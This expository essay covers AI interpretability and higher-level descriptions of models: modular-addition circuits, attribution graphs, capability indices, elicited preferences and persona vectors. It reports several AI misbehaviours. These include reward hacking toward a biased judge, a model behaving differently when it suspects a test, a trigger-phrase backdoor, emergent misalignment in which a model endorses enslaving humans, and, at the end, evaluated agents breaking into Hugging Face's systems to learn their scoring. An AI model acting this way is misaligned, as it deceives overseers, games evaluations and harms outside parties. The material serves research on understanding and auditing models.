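Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, ask whether a higher level can be explained without details from the level below. The higher-level explanation does not have to be better than the lower-level one. When a computer carries out the instruction c = a + b, for example, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. Rosas and colleagues propose that a natural system has something like software when one of its higher levels is independent of lower-level details in this way.

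They call a higher level *informationally closed* if its own past gives as many bits of information about its future as the complete lower-level past does. Hoel's grouping meets this condition, because once we know that the system is in A, knowing which of the three states it is in does not help predict whether it will be in A or B next. This is true for any distribution over how often each state is set.

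Other groupings can leave out information that would improve predictions. Suppose that states 1 and 2 form one group and states 3 and 4 another. State 3 leads to the first group two thirds of the time, while state 4 never does. When the system starts in the second group, someone who has just begun to watch would make better predictions if she knew the exact state.

Rosas and colleagues prove that *causal closure* is equivalent to informational closure, although it sounds more demanding. To test for it, one groups together all the detailed histories that give the same predictions about the higher level's future, much as Myhill and Nerode grouped sequences of button presses, and then groups the higher-level histories in the same way. The level is causally closed if the two sets of groups correspond one to one, because every difference that matters to its future is then visible at that level.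 Rosas and colleagues add that this analysis shows what interventions would do only if the detailed description includes everything relevant. Otherwise it gives a best guess from the available data.

A level can be closed but uninteresting. If part of a system is pure noise, like a series of coin tosses, nothing can predict its future, so its past is as good a predictor as anything else. Rosas and colleagues address this by comparing the simplest automata that reproduce each level's statistics. The automaton for pure noise has only one state, as does the automaton for a quantity that never changes, so they class the two together. The same comparison stops them from counting two copies of one process as two different levels.

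Hoel objects that closure only shows which higher-level descriptions are valid, not what they contribute to causation. *Emergence* (2025) raises a related doubt about how closure relates to novelty, which many people expect of anything called emergent. These are fair objections to closure as a theory of emergence. But someone deciding whether to look inside a system needs to know whether the higher-level description is valid, not whether it has causal powers of its own.

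Higher-level descriptions of real systems are closed only within limits. The temperature of a well-mixed room predicts what the furnace will do about as well as a list of all the air molecules would. But if the thermostat hangs next to a heat register, the room's average temperature is not enough to predict this. Similarly, the instruction c = a + b holds only while the computer is working properly. A chip that overheats may give the wrong sum, and the values of a and b can't be used to predict when. The instruction is therefore closed only if the lower-level description is limited to working chips.

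## Mechanistic explanations of neural networks

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a trained neural network by its internal components and computations. A complete list of the network's weights does not explain it, just as a complete record of the 6502 processor's transistors did not show how the processor adds. Researchers look for components that correspond to something recognisable, trace how these affect one another, and then change some of them to see whether the output changes as predicted.

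### Neurons, directions and features

The obvious components to study first are individual units, called neurons. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, recounts that early work on image-recognition networks found neurons for wheels and for cars. The car neuron became active partly because wheel neurons were responding to the lower part of the picture. This approach soon proved difficult in language models, because most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

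The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing a direction, meaning a particular mixture of activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three things. Its activity is a point on a plane, and the three things can have directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, with a strength of 1, measuring along its direction gives 1. Measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, which the next layer can treat as zero. If the first two are present together, each measures 0.5, and if all three are present at equal strength, they cancel out. The arrangement works only while few things are present at once. Real layers have thousands of neurons, with room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions.

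A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, then rebuilds the activations from that list. Each position in the list has its own direction, called a *feature*, which researchers label by reading the texts that activate it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, but says even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

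*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that people use "feature" both for something inside the model and for the thing in the world that it stands for. The connection between the two is a hypothesis. A direction that is active whenever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge might stand for the bridge, for San Francisco or for famous landmarks, and later layers might not use it at all. Anthropic tested the Golden Gate Bridge direction by amplifying it, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

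### Adding on a circle

Researchers have come closest to a full explanation with networks that do one small task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*.

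Hours on a clock face add modulo 12. Turning the hour hand a quarter of the way round from ten adds three hours and brings it to one. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network does something similar with 113 positions. It places the two numbers, a and b, on a circle, combines their angles, and gives every possible answer c a score, called a *logit*. On one circle the score is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is 2πk/113. The *frequency* k is the number of positions that separate 0 from 1 on that circle. The cosine is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller otherwise.

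Adding with only one circle would be unreliable. If k is 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998, so a little noise could hide the difference. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is wrong by one scores about −2.

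The same few frequencies recur in the network's weights and activations, which is some evidence for this account. A sum of five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the logits. Interventions provide stronger evidence. The network did no better than guessing when experimenters removed the five frequencies, but did slightly better than before when they removed the other 95 per cent of the frequencies. The first layer also contained a sixth frequency that later layers hardly used, so finding something in a network's activity does not show that it matters.

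Knowing the mechanism also let Nanda and colleagues track how it developed during training. They measured how well the network did with only its key frequencies and how well it did without them, and found that the circular mechanism had been growing steadily long before the jump in accuracy. The jump came when *weight decay*, a part of the training procedure that shrinks weights, removed the memorised answers. An observer who counted right answers on the unseen pairs would have seen very little progress for thousands of passes.

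### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also learn a different method for the same sums. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary *attention*, which moves information between positions in the input, in amounts that depend on the input. In the other, they fixed these amounts. They concluded that the ordinary network added angles, as if turning the hand of a clock, while the one with fixed attention used midpoints.

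On a twelve-hour dial, 12 and 1 add up to 1, and their midpoint lies near the rim, in the direction of half past twelve. 10 and 3 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies on the same line through the centre, but closer in. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies at the other end of that line, near half past six. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on this line, and every other sum has its own line. The lines cut the dial into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called the method the pizza algorithm. It needs only absolute values, which simple units produce easily, whereas the clock algorithm has to multiply.

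The pizza algorithm is weak on opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint lies at the centre, where all the lines cross. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and a single circle often fails on those pairs. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network only one of its circles, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle need not be on another. The clock network got every sum right with three circles.

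Pizza and clock networks can both learn to add correctly, so their answers alone do not distinguish them. Rosenblueth and Wiener had said that telling such boxes apart requires new inputs or outputs, and here the logits can serve as the new output. The logit of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers in the pizza network, but much less so in the clock network. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the pizza network's logits, while the clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent of it.

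This looked like multiple realisation in a very small system, and it discouraged anyone who hoped to apply findings about one network to another. In 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Thirteen numbers meet the first condition and seven meet the second, but only 10 meets both.

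The theorem does not apply directly to 59 or 113, which are prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version of it. Each neuron is active for a group of answers that lie close together on its circle. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on another, so only the right answer gets strong support from all the circles. If this is correct, the number of circles needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and in their experiments it did. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured frequencies that divide it exactly. In networks of up to four layers, they could usually replace neurons with the waves the theory predicts without losing accuracy. They do not know why some simple networks learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while networks with more layers, or with a trainable first step, learn only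 a handful.

In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, much the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) analysed two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They examined all the neurons with the same frequency together instead of one at a time. The inputs to these neurons formed the flat disc of midpoints in both the pizza network and the supposed clock network, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. They found the same across hundreds of other networks, and concluded that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. The only exception was a network that received its two numbers side by side instead of mixed together. Its activity formed the surface of a doughnut, and the disc is a flattened version of that shape.

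The two papers reconcile the clock and the pizza in different ways. If the two networks share only an abstract algorithm, they can still have different mechanisms. If both form the same disc, the 2023 description of the clock network was partly wrong, even though the researchers had complete access to a tiny network and understood its task perfectly. The revision keeps the circles, the frequencies and the cosine-shaped scores, but changes the account of the middle step, where the network combines two separate angles into one.

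Later work has found the same ingredients elsewhere. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network uses the same trigonometric identities to add numbers given as pictures. Numbers that wrap round suit a circle well, so it is perhaps unsurprising that different networks end up with one, but most of what a language model does has no such neat structure.

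### Tracing a language model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the same three steps to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a *replacement model*, in which 30 million features take the place of the neurons. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, calls the component that supplies these features a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder approximates the computation the layers perform on them, so researchers can trace how one feature affects another.

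For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. They drop the weak connections and group related features by hand. The resulting *attribution graph* describes the replacement model, so they treat it as a hypothesis about the original and test it by changing features in the original model.

When prompted to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the lesions in the microprocessor study gave, because many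 kinds of damage could stop a model from producing "Austin", but few would make it produce the capital of California. The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step explanation is correct but incomplete.

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got this answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, so the model's account of its own mechanism was wrong.

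The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example was a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for adding two 9s changed the model's prediction to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in these, they say, they found only a small fraction of the mechanism. Where the replacement model fails to match the original, the graph contains *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret. The graph also takes the model's attention patterns as given. When the model had to produce the opposite of "small", one crucial step seemed to run through attention, and the graph omitted it. Some interventions also had to be unnaturally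 strong. To make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal level. An intervention that strong might work through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

### Known targets and unknown ones

While Anthropic was publishing these graphs in March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that the results had disappointed them, and that sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe is a simple baseline, a single direction that researchers fit to labelled examples of harmful and harmless messages. The autoencoders' features did particularly badly on messages unlike the examples.

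Researchers need to know what to look for before they can fit a probe, but people hoped that sparse autoencoders would also reveal things nobody had thought of. Lindsey and colleagues accept that a probe may be simpler once someone has a hypothesis, but they expect that finding the hypothesis will often be harder. DeepMind's result is therefore weaker evidence against using features for exploration than against using them as detectors. It is still a bad sign, because the activations contained information about harmful intent that the features captured poorly.

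Amodei describes an Anthropic exercise in which one team secretly gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams looked for it. More than one team found the flaw, and some of those used interpretability tools productively, but the exercise does not show that they needed the tools.

Lindsey and colleagues examined a model trained to please a flawed automatic judge, for example by recommending chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. Features for the judge's biases were active in every conversation with the assistant. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested improving a soup with vegetables instead of chocolate. But most of the model's tendency to suggest chocolate came from other features, which connected recipes with chocolate directly, so an auditor who found only the features for the judge's biases would have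 missed the larger cause.

Developers have also begun to inspect models' internals before release. According to Anthropic's September 2025 safety report, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that a scenario looked like a test. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with such remarks, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios. Behavioural tests alone would have made the model look slightly safer than it was.

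In these examples, researchers found something. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence that it was safe, because their tools could easily have missed the problem. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for other organisations' models, so outsiders can now check how often it works. Amodei's stated goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, which the published graphs were far from doing.

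### The case against the bottom-up approach

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott think that the whole approach is a poor bet. Their essay in AI Frontiers, from May 2025, rests on three premises:

1. Scientists understand complex systems through their higher-level properties, not by analysing the smallest parts.
2. Nobody can compress a model that fills terabytes into an explanation people can grasp without losing the unusual cases, which matter most for safety.
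3. More than a decade of work on interpretability has produced almost nothing of lasting use.

They conclude that researchers should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and start from the top instead.

In support of the first premise, Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the air. But meteorologists still explain a thunderstorm by a mechanism, in which warm, moist air rises, cools, and releases heat as its water condenses. The parts of this mechanism are bodies of air. Williams and colleagues reply to the essay on these grounds, arguing that the charge of reductionism fails because mechanisms exist at many levels. Features are already patterns across many neurons, and so are the targets of *representation engineering*, the method that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, which identifies and alters patterns of activity for traits such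 as honesty.

The remaining disagreement is about where to begin. Hendrycks and Hiscott would choose a trait and look for the activity that goes with it. Lindsey and colleagues want to assume as little as possible, because training can produce mechanisms that nobody would think to test. Their addition example supports them, since few people would have guessed the two parallel routes, and the model's own explanation described a different method. But they admit that they did not write down their guesses in advance, so their claim to have been surprised is subjective. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that single components reveal little, because models often keep most of their behaviour after losing whole layers. The Dallas example suggests one reason why the behaviour survives. If a model has two routes to an answer, removing part of one may change nothing, and researchers have to trace both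 to find this out.

### The record

The failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott list are real. Some *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly influenced a network's output, hardly changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but when researchers tried another set of texts, it responded to quite different sentences. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task, but those components explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.

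Some of these failures count more than others against mechanistic explanation. A saliency map marks parts of the input, not parts of the network, so its failure is weak evidence against accounts that identify parts of the network. The results from BERT and Chinchilla are more damaging, because they show that a component can appear to have a single role just because the researchers tried too few inputs. The essay does not discuss the attribution graphs that Anthropic had published seven weeks earlier. Lindsey and colleagues report that the main mechanisms in a successful graph become clear within an hour or two, though testing them takes longer. For the quarter of prompts on which the method works, that would be a large improvement on months.

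Amodei is more hopeful. He would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, though he worries that very powerful AI may arrive first. He supports continuing the work despite the failures because a deceptive model might behave well whenever anybody tests it, which makes its answers to questions unreliable. Inspecting its internals could provide an independent check, as long as developers do not train the model to pass the inspection. This is a strong argument for studying internals, but it does not settle which parts to study, because it supports representation engineering too.

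Researchers in the field have drawn opposite lessons from the record. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now leads DeepMind's interpretability team. In late 2025 the team argued for a *pragmatic* approach, in which researchers choose problems that matter for safety, use the simplest method that might work, and judge progress by measurable results on those problems. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied by defending the *ambitious* aim of understanding networks completely. He and his colleagues had trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, and found that these models used much simpler circuits for simple tasks. Nanda's team largely accepts the complaint about results. Gao answers that networks can be made easier to explain, a possibility Hendrycks and Hiscott do not consider, but nobody has yet done this with a model as capable as the leading ones.

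### Does compression lose what matters?

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression is the most interesting of the three because better tools would not solve the problem it describes. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can keep in mind takes about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of more than a billion. If that were possible, they say, one could presumably build a far simpler and more efficient model in the first place.

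The network that adds modulo 113 has more than 200,000 weights, but the formula for its logits fits on one line. When Nanda and colleagues used the formula in place of the network's own logits, the error on unseen sums went down. A network's file size is therefore a poor guide to the length of its shortest good explanation. But Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that this network was needlessly large for its task, as their argument implies. A language model also has to store far more facts than a paragraph can hold.

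An explanation of a network need not include all of its details. A paragraph can explain how the entries in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* are arranged and how to find one without containing the entries themselves. Similarly, the Dallas graph explains how the model reached "Austin", though nobody could use it to replace the model. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a particular purpose, rather than expect to find one true division.

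This reply works less well for safety, where the purpose may be to rule out any dangerous behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues concede that, even for simple prompts, a faithful description of the model's mechanisms would apparently require an overwhelmingly large graph. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, add that features and graphs are simplified substitutes for the model, and that people can mistake the explainer's concepts for the model's own. For example, a researcher chooses the label "Texas" for a group of features, but some of them may represent something narrower, such as law and government in Texas.

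A short mechanistic account can still cover the unusual cases. The pizza algorithm can be explained in a paragraph, and that explanation predicts that sums of numbers nearly opposite each other on a circle will be hard to compute with that circle alone. The restricted network's accuracy of 32.8 per cent does not by itself show where to expect the errors.

The argument about compression also applies to the descriptions that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. "This model is honest" is far shorter than any attribution graph. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a direction for honesty is a list of 4,096 numbers, or about eight kilobytes. If any description short enough to grasp must leave out the dangerous exceptions, these short descriptions leave them out too. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder's warning that people who look for explanations tend to search for general patterns and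 may overlook exceptions. People who start from general traits are at least as likely to overlook them.

They could answer that they use such descriptions to measure and adjust a trait, not as complete accounts of the model. But mechanists can say the same about their graphs, so the length of a description is no reason to prefer either approach. Researchers have to test a description at either level on unusual inputs to find out which exceptions it leaves out.

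## Higher-level descriptions of AI systems

People who choose or regulate AI models usually describe them without mentioning their components. They may say that one model is more capable than another, that it prefers certain outcomes, or that it is honest. Each of these descriptions is meant to cover a huge number of possible replies. It can be tested in the same way as the statement that a thermostat "keeps the room near 20 degrees", by seeing what it predicts and where those predictions fail.

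### One number for capability

Developers use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks scored from 0 to 100 per cent, to measure what models can do. A benchmark stops being useful when every new model scores near the top, and it can't be used to compare two models unless both have been tested on it. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

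*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A model whose capability is half a unit above the difficulty should score 88 per cent if the slope is 4, but 62 per cent if the slope is 1.

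Ho and colleagues fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the models share enough benchmarks to be linked. For example, benchmark 2 links a model scored on benchmarks 1 and 2 to a model scored on benchmarks 2 and 3.

The resulting capability score predicts the length of tasks a model can complete, which was not used to calculate the score. The evaluation organisation METR estimates this length at a given success rate, measuring it by the time a skilled person needs. Ho and colleagues used about 60 per cent of the models with METR estimates to fit a line from capability to the logarithm of task length, and kept the rest for checking. Capability accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. The median was 62 per cent among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison.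 On the fitted line, a model that is 0.3 units more capable can handle tasks about three times as long.

A common scale also shows trends that last longer than any single benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. But the same method also detected acceleration, on average, 38 per cent of the time in artificial data that had none, so they recommend combining it with other evidence.

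Models with similar index values can have different strengths. On a benchmark of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that involves images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted, while several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very good in its own field, and that developers can train for particular benchmarks.

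A model's value on Epoch AI's scale depends partly on the other models and benchmarks in the comparison. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so the value can change slightly when other models' results are added. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight. The scale also ranks tasks by their difficulty for AI models rather than for people, so it cannot be used to identify a human level of ability.

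### Why one number works

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first sum, in which every listed weight is positive, accounts for about half. A second, borderline one is high for models that do well on tasks requiring a series of actions but poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because Claude models score highest on it.

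The essay offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay for work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The essay takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

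This matters when predicting performance on a new kind of task. In the deep world, a high index value would be a good reason to expect success. In the contingent world, it would mean much less unless the developer had trained for something similar. High correlations between benchmarks do not show which world we are in. Epoch AI found that single benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with the index, but the index is calculated from those benchmarks, and newer models tend to be better at everything. The correlations also describe how a population of models varies, so they do not show that any one model contains a general ability.

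### Preferences from forced choices

A capability score does not show what a model will do with its abilities. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by asking 23 language models to choose between outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. Each model saw two at a time and had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

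They then gave each outcome a *utility*, which measures how strongly the model favours it. Because the model's answers vary, they treated each utility as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

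No set of utilities can fit choices that prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in less than 1 per cent of triples for the largest models. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

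The most widely discussed results were exchange rates between human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N people from each country with the curve a ln N + b, then calculated how many people from each of two countries gave equal utility. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives from the United States for one from Japan. Because the curve is logarithmic, these rates are very sensitive to the fitted values of a and b. If a is the same for both countries, halving the difference between their values of b reduces a rate of ten to about three.

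Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced the ranking. They gave GPT-4o pairs from 11 countries and a scale with four answers, each favouring one side or the other, and it showed uneven preferences, as before. When they added a fifth answer, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

They also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation, for example by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. The average shift in the models' answers was often larger than the standard deviation of human answers across countries.

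Mazeika and colleagues had also checked their method by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rewording them and relabelling the options. GPT-4o's utilities remained strongly correlated across these versions. But the model still had to pick one of two outcomes, so the checks could not show what would happen if it were free to decline.

The model's orderly ranking under forced choice may reflect real leanings, since a model without any would be unlikely to produce one. Developers train models to give answers like "no preference", so such answers do not reveal the model's real opinion. The forced choices and the neutral answers are both regular, and each predicts more answers of the same kind. To find out whether either predicts anything else, researchers have to look at the model's behaviour outside the questionnaire.

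### Whether preferences motivate anything

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this with seven more recent models. They first repeated the forced choices and fitted utilities, which correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Then they asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other.

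A panel of three language models compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promises. Over 8,400 pairs, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time when ties were excluded, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out two possible explanations for this null result: that the models always wrote as well as they could, and that the judges could not recognise better writing. When they added a plain instruction to try hard, the work won 76.8 per cent of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also improved the work. The work got worse when the sponsor's cause was one that most developers would train a model to reject, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work from a prompt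 that named no cause.

A description of the model's preferences can be accurate about its choices but useless for predicting its effort. Preferences can still predict other conduct. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the donations they recommended and some of their refusals. A sponsor's promise in a prompt is also an unusual reward, and a model might respond differently if its own actions brought about the outcome. But someone who hears that a model "values" one country's citizens above another's will naturally expect it to work harder for them, and here it did not.

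### Character

A broader kind of description treats a model as having a character that shows in many situations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found an effect that is hard to describe otherwise. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The training data contained nothing about politics, violence or AI. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators, gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time to a selected set of open questions, whereas the original model almost never did.

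In one control experiment, the training used the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a computer security class. That training did not produce the broad change. The code alone cannot explain the effect, which seems to have depended on the kind of assistant that would write it. An assistant that secretly sabotages its users' programs is malicious, and a malicious assistant might also give bad medical advice. Someone who described the training only as "more insecure code" would have had no reason to expect the broad change.

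OpenAI researchers later found evidence for this reading inside the models. In a 2025 paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after such training. One feature that had become more active also responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Amplifying it made a normal model give more malicious answers, and suppressing it made a retrained model give fewer. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

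On this account, a language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of speaker, and later training makes one kind, or *persona*, more likely. This explains why a narrow change in behavior can spread to other behavior, and why a small amount of harmless training can reverse it.

"Malicious" is still a poor description of any single answer, because most of the retrained GPT-4o's answers were ordinary. Betley and colleagues also found that bad answers became more common when they asked for replies in a format resembling code, whereas a person's malice would not depend on the format requested. They trained another version to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, and it gave malicious answers only when the phrase was present. Someone who tested that model without knowing the phrase would have described its character wrongly, however many ordinary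 questions they asked.

### Directions for traits

Researchers can also look for a trait in the model's activations. *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues, made this approach well known. Its basic method is to prompt a model in contrasting ways, such as asking it to answer honestly or dishonestly, record a layer's activations in each case, and find the direction in which they differ. They can then measure how far a new activation lies along that direction, or push it further along and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

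In a simplified example with two neurons, the average activations are 3 and 1 when the model is honest and 1 and 2 when it is not, so the difference is (2, −1). Adding a positive multiple of this difference to the activations makes them more like those of an honest answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott, who favour this top-down approach, report in AI Frontiers that researchers have used it to make models more honest, more resistant to attacks and less able to recall dangerous knowledge.

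*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, automated the first step. Given a trait's name and a short description, a language model writes the contrasting instructions and test questions. The *persona vector* is the average activation in answers that show the trait minus the average in answers that do not. The researchers focused on evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up, in two small open models. They retrained these models on various datasets and measured how far each model's activations shifted along a vector. This shift correlated strongly with how much the model showed the trait afterwards (coefficients from 0.76 to 0.97).

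Pushing against a trait's vector after training reduced the trait but could make the model worse at other things. Pushing towards the vector during training worked better. The proposed explanation is that the push already produces the trait that the bad data would otherwise train into the model, so training changes the weights less and the model is closer to normal once the push stops.

A persona vector measures activity inside the network, and it passes both halves of Craver's test for relevance, since changing the activity changes the trait and bringing out the trait changes the activity. But it does not describe the network's parts and how they affect one another. It summarizes the state of a whole layer in one number, much as temperature does for a room full of air. That number does not show which earlier components produced it or how later ones turn it into flattery. If researchers traced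 those connections, the vector could become a part in a mechanistic explanation, like the features for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Examining a model's internals also does not guarantee that the label is right. "Evil" instructions may produce melodramatic language as well as harmful intentions, and the average difference will contain both. A model that did harm in a calm, professional tone might then have a low score. The method also measures only traits that the researchers chose in advance, so it would not detect a trait that nobody thought to name.

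### What the agents were trying to find out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber-security skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An *agent* here is a language model that can use tools and take many steps on its own. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and in its August 2026 report it explained their conduct largely by their apparent aim of finding out how the evaluation scored them.

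This is a practical use of the intentional stance. It makes thousands of separate commands intelligible and helps investigators decide what to do. For example, if the agents were seeking the scoring method, hiding the answers to the tasks more carefully would not have removed the reason for the attack.

Evidence for a motive of this kind has to come from cases where rival motives would lead to different behavior. Agents that wanted the answers should look for files containing them and use any they find. Agents that wanted to understand the scoring should read the scoring program and keep looking even when they already have an answer. The more often agents pass over something that a motive would lead them to take, the weaker that motive is as an explanation. Researchers can compare motives in this way from the agents' behavior, without examining their internal mechanisms.

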